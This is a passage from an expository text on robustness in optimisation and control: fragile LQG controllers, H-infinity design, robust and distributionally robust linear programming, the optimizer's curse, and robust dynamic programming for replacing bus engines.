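The filter predicts how each command will move the plant. If m is 1, the prediction is right, and the errors in the estimates don't depend on what the controller does. Otherwise, each command moves the plant by more or less than predicted, which adds to those errors. The regulator uses the estimates to choose the next command, which creates a second feedback loop. The strength of this loop is proportional to (m − 1)df, which is why large gains leave such a small stability margin. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the full-state margins would still apply if the filter's model changed with the plant, but in practice the filter keeps the old model.

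The cost function doesn't penalise a small stability margin. It averages over the disturbances and the measurement noise with m fixed at 1, so two controllers that perform equally well at m = 1 have the same cost even if one fails at 1.001 and the other at 2. Minimising this cost therefore favours the slightest improvement at m = 1 over any amount of margin. With q and σ at 1, the optimal controller has an infinite long-run cost at m = 1.06, but the optimisation doesn't take this into account.

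A defender of expected utility can reply that the designer should have included uncertainty about m. If m had a 1% chance of being 1.1, this controller's expected cost would be infinite, and a designer minimising expected cost would choose another. But the choice of distribution then matters a great deal. Suppose the designer gives m a normal distribution centred on 1, which leaves some chance that m is so close to zero that the input barely reaches the plant. A plant that is unstable without control will then remain unstable, so every fixed linear controller has an infinite expected cost. Millner's climate policies could not be ranked for the same reason, and here too the recommendation may depend on where the designer cuts off the distribution.

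Learning the plant's behaviour more precisely would also help, but this can take a lot of data when the plant is fragile. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the extra cost of any method that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a controller. The limit rises with the cost's sensitivity to model errors and falls as the data become more informative. They apply it to classic examples, including variants of Doyle's, and find that systems that are hard to control robustly can also need far more data.

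### Choosing reasonable weights

In an undated letter to Doyle, the control engineer Sigurd Skogestad raises the possibility that competent engineers never encounter the problem in Doyle's example. He writes that LQG control is now used almost everywhere in the form of model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation over the near future, yet engineers seldom mention poor gain margins. He asks whether the problem disappears when they choose reasonable weights.

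Skogestad thought the oddest feature of the example was that the same disturbance enters both states. He recalculated the controller with a disturbance that enters only at the plant's input, so that it affects x₂ directly and x₁ only through x₂. With q and σ at 1, this hardly helped. The controller tolerated gains only between 0.91 and 1.08, and its phase margin was 9°. But when he raised σ in the filter's design to a million, the range widened to between 0.52 and 6.05. At a trillion, the controller had almost the same margins as one with full measurement, which tolerates any gain above 0.47. With Doyle's original disturbance, no value of σ gives acceptable margins.

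Engineers call this technique loop transfer recovery. A filter designed for very large disturbances gives less weight to the model's predictions and more to the measurements, so errors in the model matter less. But the measurements are noisy, and if the real disturbances are small, the controller reacts to a lot of noise. The table gives the average cost when the real σ is 1, the actual gain is as expected, and only the filter's design changes.

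| σ in the filter's design | Range of stable gains | Average cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 560 times |

Getting the full margins here means giving up a lot of performance, though a useful part of them can be had for a much smaller loss. Like Hansen and Sargent's worst-case prior, the inflated σ need not match what the designer believes. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the technique works only on "minimum phase" plants, which excludes, for example, plants that first move the wrong way when the input changes.

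Skogestad also tried a PID controller, the simple kind that most factories use. It responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. He tuned it with his own standard rule, without optimisation, and it tolerated any gain above 0.33 and had a phase margin of 46°. But an extra delay of 0.08 seconds would destabilise it, compared with 0.13 seconds for Doyle's LQG controller and 0.27 seconds for the one with σ at a trillion.

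More recent work suggests that sensible weights are not enough. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated LQG controllers for one of the mirror-alignment systems at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 controllers, whose noise can hide faint signals. The cost reflected astronomers' two aims, to keep the mirrors steady and to detect merging neutron stars as far away as possible. They tried many ways of weighting these aims, but every resulting controller had a phase margin below 10°, whereas engineers usually require at least 30°. LIGO's instruments drift, so none of these controllers would have been safe to use. The cost function was reasonable, but it had no term for errors in the model.

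### H-infinity control

The main worst-case alternative is H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1979. The name refers to the space of functions that the theory uses. Any disturbance is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a linear system amplifies or weakens each by a different amount. LQG control minimises the average squared response across all frequencies, whereas H-infinity control minimises the peak response, at the worst single frequency. This is essentially Wald's minimax rule applied to a machine. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, describes it as a game in which the designer seeks the best protection against the worst disturbance that nature can produce.

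The peak matters even more for errors in the model. Let L be the combined response of the controller and plant around the loop at a given frequency, as a complex number that records both strength and timing. The system is on the edge of instability when L equals −1, because a wave then returns from its trip around the loop at exactly the strength and timing needed to sustain itself. The designer states the largest relative error, W, that the model might have at each frequency. An error can then move L by at most W|L|, and it can't reach −1 if W|L| is less than the distance |1 + L|. Writing T for L/(1 + L), the condition is

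W|T| < 1 at every frequency.

If the nominal system is stable and the errors don't change the number of unstable modes in the loop, the condition guarantees stability for every error in the set. If it fails at any frequency, some error in the set will destabilise the system. The uncertainty set consists of all plants whose response stays within the stated distance of the model's, and the designer has to choose that distance.

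A designer who optimises only for robustness gets a useless result. Kwakernaak points out that if the plant is stable without control, a controller that does nothing makes T zero and passes the robustness test perfectly. The designer must therefore include performance in the criterion, usually by weighting the response to disturbances more heavily at some frequencies than at others.

The table compares three controllers for the one-state plant from earlier, x′ = x + u, with a disturbance added to the right-hand side, q set to 1 and the whole state measured. The first row shows the controller with the lowest average cost, and the other two have higher gains.

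| Gain k | Average cost | Peak response | Largest relative error tolerated | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.85 | 59% | 0.52 seconds |
| 5 | 3.25 | 1.27 | 80% | 0.28 seconds |
| 20 | 10.6 | 1.05 | 95% | 0.08 seconds |

Raising the gain from 2.41 to 5 lowers the peak response by 31% and raises the average cost by 35%. Raising it further lowers the peak towards 1, while the average cost grows without limit. A designer who minimised only the peak would therefore choose an infinite gain. Higher gains also tolerate less delay, so protecting against the set of errors in the fourth column can reduce protection against others. A delay causes a relative error of up to 200% at high frequencies, far outside that set.

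If the set is too large, a controller may fail the test even though it would work on every real plant. This can happen when the only real uncertainty is the value of one component, because a bound on the whole response will include many plants that could never exist.

Doyle (1996) concedes in *Robust and optimal control* that preparing for an adversary who concentrates on the worst frequency "would seem misguided", because most real disturbances are spread over many frequencies. Engineers accepted this compromise because the same mathematics also handled errors in the model. Later researchers found ways to guard against the worst model while still treating noise as an average. MacMillan and McCuller took a related approach at LIGO, minimising the LQG cost subject to an H-infinity limit on the peak response. Their controllers had acceptable margins and resembled those LIGO's engineers had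 tuned by hand.

Worst-case design cannot guarantee a fixed margin for every plant either. *40 years of robust control*, the slides for a workshop talk (Doyle, 2014), gives a limit that applies to any controller. If errors in a plant grow at a rate p and the controller reacts after a delay τ, the peak of T is at least exp(pτ). For a person who balances a metre-long stick on one hand with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, p is about 3.1 per second and the peak is at least 2.6. By the condition above, no strategy can guarantee stability against relative errors of more than 39% at every frequency. With a 20-centimetre stick, the limit falls to 12%. Doyle calls the idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" partly for this reason, but still says LQG control can be "gratuitously fragile", meaning more fragile than the plant requires.

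### Robust controllers with fragile settings

H-infinity methods protect against the errors the designer specifies, which are normally errors about the plant. The controller's coefficients may also be slightly wrong, because components vary and computers round numbers. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) examined controllers from several optimal and worst-case methods, including H-infinity. In its examples, tiny changes in a controller's coefficients made the whole system unstable.

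In one example, the designer wanted the plant to tolerate as much extra gain as possible. The resulting controller could withstand 3.5 times the expected gain, but a 0.08% fall in gain would destabilise it. Moreira and Basilio report in *Fragility problem revisited* that an inaccurate calculation had produced the wrong controller. The correct controller was still unusable, because it failed when the gain fell by 0.35% or when its own coefficients changed by as little as 0.14%.

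They blame the criterion, which rewarded tolerance of extra gain but not of lost gain, so the optimisation improved the first at the expense of the second. They instead minimised the peak of 1/(1 + L), which keeps L well away from −1 in every direction. This is also an H-infinity problem, and its solution tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 and errors of up to 14.2% in the coefficients. Pertti Mäkilä had similarly argued in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) that the examples were poor, that the fragility was already well known and that a better criterion would remove it.

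Some of the apparent fragility also came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya measured it. For a controller that suspends an object magnetically, they concluded that changes of more than about 10⁻¹³% in the coefficients could cause instability. Moreira and Basilio found that every coefficient could change by 6.58% at once without causing instability. Keel and Bhattacharyya had divided the norm of the change by the norm of the whole coefficient vector, whose largest entry was nearly 10¹⁸. The change that caused instability was mainly an 80% cut to a coefficient of about 1,500, which was tiny relative to the largest coefficients.

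## Linear programs whose optimal solutions fail under small errors

An LQG controller averages over random disturbances, but much everyday planning uses a simpler calculation that replaces each uncertain number with a single estimate and optimises as if the estimates were exact. The standard form of this calculation is the linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

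Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs a week. A table earns $30 and takes 2 hours of labour and a sheet of plywood. A chair earns $20 and takes 1 hour and a sheet. The workshop has 150 hours and 100 sheets, so the problem is to maximise 30x + 20y subject to

2x + y ≤ 150

x + y ≤ 100

with neither x nor y below zero. The best plan is 50 tables and 50 chairs, which earns $2,500 and uses every hour and every sheet. If the plan left some of both over, the workshop could make a little more furniture and earn more. The best plan therefore lies on the edge of what is possible, normally at a corner where several limits meet, and the same is true with thousands of variables.

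A plan on the edge has nothing in reserve, so if the estimates for labour and plywood are each as likely to be slightly low as slightly high, independently of each other, the workshop has a 75% chance of running short of at least one of them. The shortage would be small in this example. If everything needs 1% more than expected, the workshop lacks an hour and a half of labour and one sheet of plywood.

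### Ninety standard problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* that shortages can be much larger in realistic problems. They tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a collection used to compare solvers. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) print one of these constraints in full in *Robust Optimization*. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387, with weights such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. These weights are probably measurements or forecasts, which nobody knows to seven digits.

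At the optimal solution, one positive term adds about 104,958 to the sum, and seven negative terms subtract about 104,935. The difference is exactly the required 23.387. If the seven uncertain weights are all wrong by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by about 105, which is 450% of the required value. Errors are rarely all unfavourable at once, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the draws. When it failed, the shortfall averaged about 125% of the required value, and in 18% of all draws it exceeded 150% of that value.

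Across the whole collection of 90 problems, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated the weights in equality constraints and simple fractions such as 1/2 as exact and the other numbers as uncertain, as they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002). With random errors of only 0.01%, the optimal solutions of 13 problems broke some constraint by more than 50% of its required value. In six of the 13 the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

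They then looked for solutions that would satisfy every constraint for all errors up to a stated size. With errors of up to 0.1%, the best such solution was never more than 1% worse than the nominal optimum on the original objective.

The percentages need careful reading, because a shortfall of 105 looks enormous beside a requirement of 23.4 but small beside flows of 105,000. How much it matters depends on what the constraint represents. A company short of cash may be able to borrow, whereas a shortage of an ingredient may stop production. The more useful finding is that planners could have avoided the violations, serious or not, with only a small loss in the objective value.

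### Ignoring uncertainty instead of averaging over it

These failures are not evidence against expected utility, because the nominal optimum is calculated from a single estimate of each uncertain number, without averaging over the possible errors. It is therefore best only if the estimates are exactly right.

In an example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, a company can extract the active ingredient for a drug from either of two raw materials. At the estimated concentrations, the ingredient costs $10,000 per gram from the first and $9,995 from the second. The optimal solution of the linear program is therefore to buy only the second, for a predicted profit of $8,820. But the ingredient's concentration in the second material varies by 2% either way, compared with 0.5% in the first. If it is 2% low, the company must cut production, and profit falls by about a fifth. If high and low concentrations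 are equally likely, the average profit is about $7,850.

A plan that works for every concentration within these ranges buys only the first material and earns a certain $8,295. This is 6% less than the nominal plan's predicted profit but more than the nominal plan earns on average, so someone maximising expected profit would also prefer it. The nominal plan saves 0.05% on the price of the ingredient but has four times the variability.

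### The robust version of one constraint

Robust optimisation finds the best solution that satisfies every constraint for all data in an uncertainty set. Take the constraint

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

and suppose each true coefficient lies within dⱼ of its estimate aⱼ. In the worst case, every error pushes the sum up, and the error in the coefficient of xⱼ adds dⱼ|xⱼ|. The constraint therefore holds for all possible errors if and only if

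a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

A. L. Soyster introduced this approach in 1973. The result is still a linear program, because a new variable yⱼ with −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ can replace |xⱼ|. If the workshop allows for 1% errors in its labour and plywood needs, it makes an average of 49.5 of each item a week and earns $2,475, so the price of robustness is 1%.

Soyster's version can be very cautious when there are many coefficients, since a hundred independent errors will hardly ever all be at their worst at once. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed protecting against at most Γ of them. Their constraint is

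a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

The designer chooses Γ, the budget of uncertainty. Setting it to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to n gives Soyster's. This problem can also be written as a linear program.

If more than Γ coefficients go wrong, the constraint may still hold, because some errors will cancel out. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and within their stated ranges, the probability of a violation is at most

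exp(−Γ²/2n).

Ben-Tal and colleagues give a proof that replaces symmetry with the weaker assumption that the errors average zero. In outline, let dⱼ|xⱼ| be the exposure of term j and m the smallest of the Γ largest exposures. The added reserve is Γm plus the amounts by which the larger exposures exceed m. Those excesses can never use up more than their own part of the reserve, so the constraint can fail only if the remaining errors, each between −m and m, add up to more than Γm. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded independent variables, the probability that n such errors add up to more than s is at most exp(−s²/(2nm²)). Setting s to Γm gives the bound.

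With n = 100, a budget of 30 gives exp(−4.5), or about 1%. The designer holds back enough for the 30 largest exposures instead of all 100. The budget that guarantees 1% grows only with the square root of n, so for 10,000 uncertain coefficients it is about 303, or 3% of them. With nine or fewer coefficients, the formula gives a budget of at least n, which is Soyster's full protection. The budget would therefore reduce the reserve only slightly on the PILOT4 constraint, where only seven uncertain terms are active and one of them accounts for half the total.

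The bound is often loose. If 100 equal exposures independently take their maximum error, in either direction with equal probability, the true chance of a violation at Γ = 30 is below 0.1%. But the bound depends on the errors being independent. If a single cause, such as a miscalibrated instrument, gives all 100 coefficients the same relative error, uniformly distributed over its range, the constraint fails whenever that error exceeds 30% of its maximum, which happens with probability 35%.

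### A curve of protection against cost

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items from 200 without exceeding a weight limit. Each weight could be wrong by up to 10%. Full protection reduced the value of the selection by 5.5%. A budget of 36.8 reduced it by 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit was then at most 0.57%, according to a sharper version of their bound.

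Protection costs more in a portfolio problem from Ben-Tal and colleagues. An investor divides $1 between a bank account that pays 5% and 199 assets with independent returns. The asset with the highest expected return averages 35%, but it can return anything from −30% to 100%. The others have lower averages and narrower ranges, but any of them may return less than the bank account. The robust problem maximises a promised return, which the portfolio should reach in every case the budget covers. The table extends their calculation to other budgets.

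| Budget Γ | Promised return | Bound on the chance of earning less | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | No useful bound | 35% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 28% |
| 20 | 17% | 37% | 25% |
| 30.3 | 14% | 10% | 23% |
| 45.9 | 10% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 60 | 7.6% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 199 | 5% | 0 | 5% |

With no protection, the investor puts everything into one asset, and with full protection, she puts everything in the bank. With partial protection, she spreads the money over many assets. Most of the fall in average return from 35% to 20% comes from this diversification. Someone with linear utility would see no benefit in diversifying, but a cautious investor might well accept the lower return.

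The bound makes the investor more cautious than she needs to be. Ben-Tal and colleagues simulated the portfolio with a budget of 45.9, assuming each return took the lowest or highest value in its range with equal probability. The portfolio earned less than the promised return about 50 times less often than the 0.5% they had allowed. They then lowered the budget to 30.3, which raised the promised return to 14%, and the portfolio still fell short in only 0.42% of simulations. Choosing the budget this way relies on the simulated distribution being right, so the investor loses some of the bound's protection against a wrong one.

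### When protection is cheap

Protecting against small errors reduces performance only slightly when many solutions are nearly as good as the best one and only some of them are fragile. In an example from structural engineering, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a framework of thin bars, fixed at one end, to be as stiff as possible under a given load. An unplanned load 1% as large could strain the optimal design 17 times as much as the load it was designed for. A robust design was only 0.24% less stiff under the intended load, and it withstood small loads from any direction.

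In their antenna example, protecting against errors worsens the objective value by a larger percentage, but the case for protection is just as clear. The antenna combines 40 rings and should respond strongly, between 0.9 and 1, to signals from one range of directions and as weakly as possible to signals from the rest. In the nominal design, the strongest unwanted response was 0.018 without errors, but random errors of 0.1% in the ring settings raised it to between 97 and 536, which makes the antenna useless. Soyster's method gave a design with an unwanted response of 0.11, six times the nominal figure, but this hardly changed even with errors of 2%. Using an ellipsoid as the uncertainty set, which leaves out cases where many errors are extreme at once, reduced the unwanted response to about 0.065.

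Protection sacrifices a lot of value when the uncertain quantity is itself the source of the value, as with the returns in the portfolio. It can also do so because the method protects each constraint separately. Suppose two depots must each hold enough stock to meet local demand. Total demand never exceeds 100 units, but all of it could arise at either depot. A robust plan must therefore put 100 units in each, twice the maximum total demand. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that knowing how the data in different constraints are linked never helps when the planner must fix every decision in advance.

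If some decisions can wait, the company can keep 100 units in a central store and ship them once orders arrive. Robust optimisation can represent this by making the later decisions functions of the data. The best functions are usually too hard to compute, so planners often consider only linear ones.

### What the uncertainty set represents

A good uncertainty set need not contain any possible outcome. For example, if 100 errors always take one of their two extreme values, their sizes, as fractions of their maximum, add up to 100 in every possible outcome. A budget of 30 limits the set to errors whose sizes add up to no more than 30, so the set contains none of these outcomes. Yet a solution that is safe for the whole set is also safe in more than 99.9% of them. Like Hansen and Sargent's worst-case prior, the set does not have to describe anyone's beliefs.

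The designer therefore has to justify the set by the solutions it produces. She has to judge which numbers are uncertain, how large the errors can be and whether they are likely to occur together. Robust optimisation gives no guarantee for data outside the set, so a design that is certain to survive errors of 15% may fail at 15.1%.

Ben-Tal and colleagues regard the freedom to enlarge the set as an advantage over probabilities. An engineer who has calculated the thickness of a bar can add 30% to 50% for safety, and a robust planner can similarly widen the ranges. Probabilities must sum to one, so making some scenarios more likely makes others less likely. They also doubt that PILOT4's data have a meaningful distribution, because PILOT4 is a single problem whose true coefficients are fixed but unknown. This is a fair objection to probabilities that represent long-run frequencies, but a weaker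 one to Savage's, which also apply to fixed but unknown quantities.

A more practical reason to use uncertainty sets is that they require less computation. No known general method quickly computes the exact probability that a linear constraint fails, even when the errors are independent and uniformly distributed. Estimating a probability of one in a million by simulation takes millions of trials for every candidate solution. With an uncertainty budget, the planner solves one somewhat larger linear program.

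### Learning the set from data

Planners with good records can base the set on past forecast errors. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for doing this, scores each past error by how unusual it is. To cover the next outcome with probability at least 90%, a planner with 99 past errors takes the 90th smallest score and includes every outcome that scores no higher. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It can therefore fail if conditions change.

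Many sets cover 90% of outcomes, and some lead to much worse decisions than others. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) therefore use a set with flat faces and choose the angles of the faces to minimise the worst-case loss of the resulting decision. If an investor holds a lot of one asset, for example, the set should be tight in the direction where that asset does badly and can be loose elsewhere. But shaping a set to fit past errors will make it look safer than it is, which is an example of the optimiser's curse. To restore the coverage guarantee, they fix the shape and then use fresh data to set the size.

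Even with a well-shaped set of this kind, only the worst outcome counts, whether it is routine or barely plausible. Distributionally robust optimisation instead uses a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set, and minimises the highest expected loss over it. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility written in terms of losses. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

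Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a set like Scarf's stays wide even when data are plentiful. Newer methods start from the recorded data and include every distribution within a chosen distance of them, often the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves. With 100 recorded returns, lowering every return by 1 percentage point takes as much work as lowering a single return by 100 points. A planner who sets the distance at 1 point therefore also guards against a 1% chance of a disaster that never occurred in the data.

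*Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a study of financial planning, notes that Wasserstein sets can include scenarios that are not already on the list, while the simpler mixture and box sets can only change the probabilities of those that are. The radius of a Wasserstein set controls how cautious the decision is, as *Cross-Dock Door Design under Uncertainty* (2025) notes in applying the method to the design of a freight terminal. A radius of zero gives ordinary averaging over the data.

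For an investor who cares only about her average return, the worst case has a simple form. If she puts a share yⱼ of her money into asset j, and the distance between two sets of returns is the ordinary straight-line distance, the lowest expected return within radius ρ is

(average return in the data) − ρ√(y₁² + … + yₙ²).

The penalty is the full ρ if she puts everything into one asset, and a tenth of that if she spreads the money equally over 100 assets. Statisticians had long used similar penalties to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data, a practice called regularisation. Kuhn and colleagues write that many of these penalties are equivalent to guarding against a set of distributions, which helps to explain why they work.

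The extra protection can take a lot of computing. With Wasserstein sets, the number of linear constraints grows very quickly, according to *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026), which develops faster algorithms for such problems. Choosing the radius is also difficult. If it shrinks to zero at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the method eventually finds the best decision under the true distribution, but with a fixed amount of data the designer must still decide how far to trust the data. Kuhn and colleagues report ample evidence that the method's decisions can outperform those from other methods in practice, but say that researchers have not yet thoroughly explored the statistical properties of these decisions.

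## Replacing bus engines when the wear estimates may be wrong

Limited data also lead to the optimiser's curse, in which the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its size in a simple case. Three options are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so if she always picks that option and trusts its estimate, she will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

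*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on them. The chosen option's average error therefore can't be below zero.

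The effect is weaker when the options share the same estimation error. If an oil company compares several ways to develop one field, a wrong estimate of the oil in the ground raises or lowers the estimated values of all the plans together and does little to favour one of them.

### Disappointment and regret

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. When all three options are worth 0, the analyst may be disappointed with the one she picks, but she loses nothing by choosing it.

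Suppose instead that the options are worth −1, 0 and 1. She now picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). Their original paper printed 0.22, which matches the average gap between the estimate for the option she picks and the true value of the best option. The remaining 0.32 of her disappointment is her average regret, the value she loses by sometimes picking a worse option.

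Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, prove that disappointment always splits into these two parts, and show that a correction that suits one purpose may not suit another. They study experiments that compare several treatments, such as versions of a web page. They recommend choosing a version with the uncorrected estimates, which give the lowest regret. When the versions are similar, they recommend predicting the winner's performance with cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value. But corrections make estimates noisier, which may leave a manager unable to tell whether the winner beats the version already in use.

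### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error of standard deviation σ. The revised estimate is

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

If every option is truly worth 0, then m and τ are both 0, every revised estimate is 0, and the disappointment disappears. If m is 0 and τ and σ are both 1, the analyst halves each estimate. Each revised estimate is the average true value of an option given the data, so it is right on average over many decisions, even for the options she chose because of the data.

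When some estimates are more precise than others, the correction can also change the decision. Let m be 0 and τ be 1. Suppose a rough study with σ = 2 estimates one option's value at 2, and a careful study with σ = 0.5 estimates another's at 1. The revised estimates are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second option looks better. But if τ is 2, they are 1.0 and 0.94, and the first looks slightly better. The analyst therefore has to know the spread of true values as well as the size of the errors, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where she would get these distributions.

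A company that runs thousands of experiments can estimate priors from its own records, but someone who faces an unusual decision has no such records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) estimate priors this way at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and adjust the correction to each experiment so that a wrong prior distorts the estimate less. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are also used to select the winner.

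### Harold Zurcher's decision

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, instead plan for the worst model that the data have not ruled out. Their test case comes from economist John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. Each month, a manager can either do ordinary maintenance, which costs more as the engine's mileage rises, or pay a fixed amount for a new engine with zero mileage.

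Blesch and Eisenhauer count mileage in steps of 5,000 miles. Maintenance costs 0.4 times the number of steps, and a new engine costs 50. They raised these costs above Rust's estimates. Under those estimates, mileage has little effect on the decision compared with other signs of wear that the manager sees but the data do not record. The model still includes those signs as a random term, so a replacement rule gives a probability of replacing the engine at each mileage.

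The manager doesn't know how quickly buses will add miles. In 4,292 monthly records from 37 buses, a bus's mileage rose by one 5,000-mile step in about 60% of months, rose by more than one step in 1.2%, and stayed on the same step in the rest. The average increase is about 0.62 steps, or 3,100 miles, a month.

A simplified version without the other signs of wear shows how this number affects the decision. If buses add s steps a month and the manager replaces engines at X steps, each engine lasts X/s months and the average monthly cost is

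50s/X + 0.2X.

The cost is lowest when X is √(250s). With s at 0.62, this means replacing the engine at about 62,000 miles, after 20 months. A pessimistic manager, who expects buses to add miles faster, should let engines run to a higher mileage, because a new engine would soon be expensive to maintain as well.

### Robust dynamic programming

The full model needs dynamic programming. Let V(x) be the value, from mileage x onwards, of making the best decision every month. It satisfies

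V(x) = the larger, over the two actions, of [utility now + δ × (average of V over next month's mileage)],

where δ, the discount factor, is 0.9999 a month. The computer starts with any guess for V, works out the right-hand side for every mileage, and uses the result as its next guess. Because δ is below 1, each round shrinks the error, and the guesses converge on the answer. The ordinary rule takes the average with the estimated probabilities, as if they were exactly right.

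Robust dynamic programming replaces that average with the lowest average over a set of distributions, which applies maxmin expected utility at every step. Blesch and Eisenhauer's set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the estimated one is at most ρ. With estimated probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the possible monthly increases, a distribution q₁, q₂, q₃ is in the set if

q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log(q₂/p₂) + q₃ log(q₃/p₃) ≤ ρ.

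They choose ρ so that the set contains the true distribution with probability of about ω, the confidence level. For three possible increases and N observations, ρ equals −log(1 − ω)/N. Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary rule, and raising ω makes the rule more cautious.

For a bus at 75,000 miles, the worst distribution in the set raises the probability of a jump of 10,000 miles or more from 1.2% to 1.7% when ω is 0.5, and to 2.5% when ω is 0.95. At that mileage, the ordinary rule keeps the old engine 25% of the time, compared with 33% for the robust rule with ω = 0.5 and 43% for the one with ω = 0.95. On one simulated bus, the ordinary rule replaced the engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, and the 0.95 rule replaced it four months later.

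These sets are wide for the amount of data. Blesch and Eisenhauer set N to 55, the average number of records at each mileage level, although they had pooled all 4,292 records to estimate a single distribution. If that distribution holds at every mileage, N should be 4,292, and the worst-case probabilities would differ from the estimated ones by only about a ninth as much.

The method also assumes that the worst distribution can be chosen separately for each mileage. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the calculation possible, but it rules out learning from past months that a fleet is running more than expected. Blesch and Eisenhauer acknowledge that it doesn't match their simulations, in which one distribution governs all mileages. The worst distributions hardly varied with mileage, though, so the mismatch probably did little harm.

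### Which rule wins, and by how much

Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months under each rule. To test the rules when the estimates are wrong, they drew actual mileage from the worst-case distribution for a given value of ω, so ω measures the size of the error. The estimates are right when ω is 0, and by 0.95 the true distribution lies on the edge of the 95% set, in the most expensive direction.

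The ordinary rule did best when the estimates were right and stayed ahead under moderate error. The rule built for a confidence level of 0.5 overtook the ordinary rule once the index passed about 0.2, and the rule built for 0.95 overtook it at about 0.5. With the index at 0.95, the ordinary rule did about 14% worse than a manager who trusted the estimates would have expected.

That 14% measures disappointment, not the benefit of a robust rule. Most of it may come from the buses running more miles, which raises costs under any rule. The simplified formula gives a rough idea of how the loss divides. The worst case in the table is based on the assumption that each extra step of mileage is equally harmful.

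| Index | Miles a month | Monthly cost, ordinary rule | 0.5 rule compared with ordinary | 0.95 rule compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,120 | 5.00 | 0.2% dearer | 0.7% dearer |
| 0.2 | 3,350 | 5.18 | About equal | 0.3% dearer |
| 0.5 | 3,520 | 5.32 | 0.2% cheaper | About equal |
| 0.95 | 3,940 | 5.66 | 0.5% cheaper | 0.7% cheaper |

The simplified version reproduces the main results of the simulation. The robust rules start to outperform the ordinary one at index values of about 0.15 and 0.48. At 0.95, the ordinary rule costs 13% more than expected, but the best robust rule saves only 0.7%. The cost curve is almost flat near the best replacement mileage, so replacing an engine a few months early or late adds little cost. Robustness also adds only 0.7% to costs when the estimates are right. For this manager, budgeting too little is a much bigger problem than using the ordinary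 rule.

The table also shows that the index is not proportional to the size of the error. At an index of 0.2, buses run about 7% more miles than estimated, at 0.5 about 13%, and at 0.95 about 26%. A robust rule starts to outperform the ordinary one when the true mileage is roughly halfway between the estimate and the worst case the robust rule was designed for.

### Choosing how cautious to be

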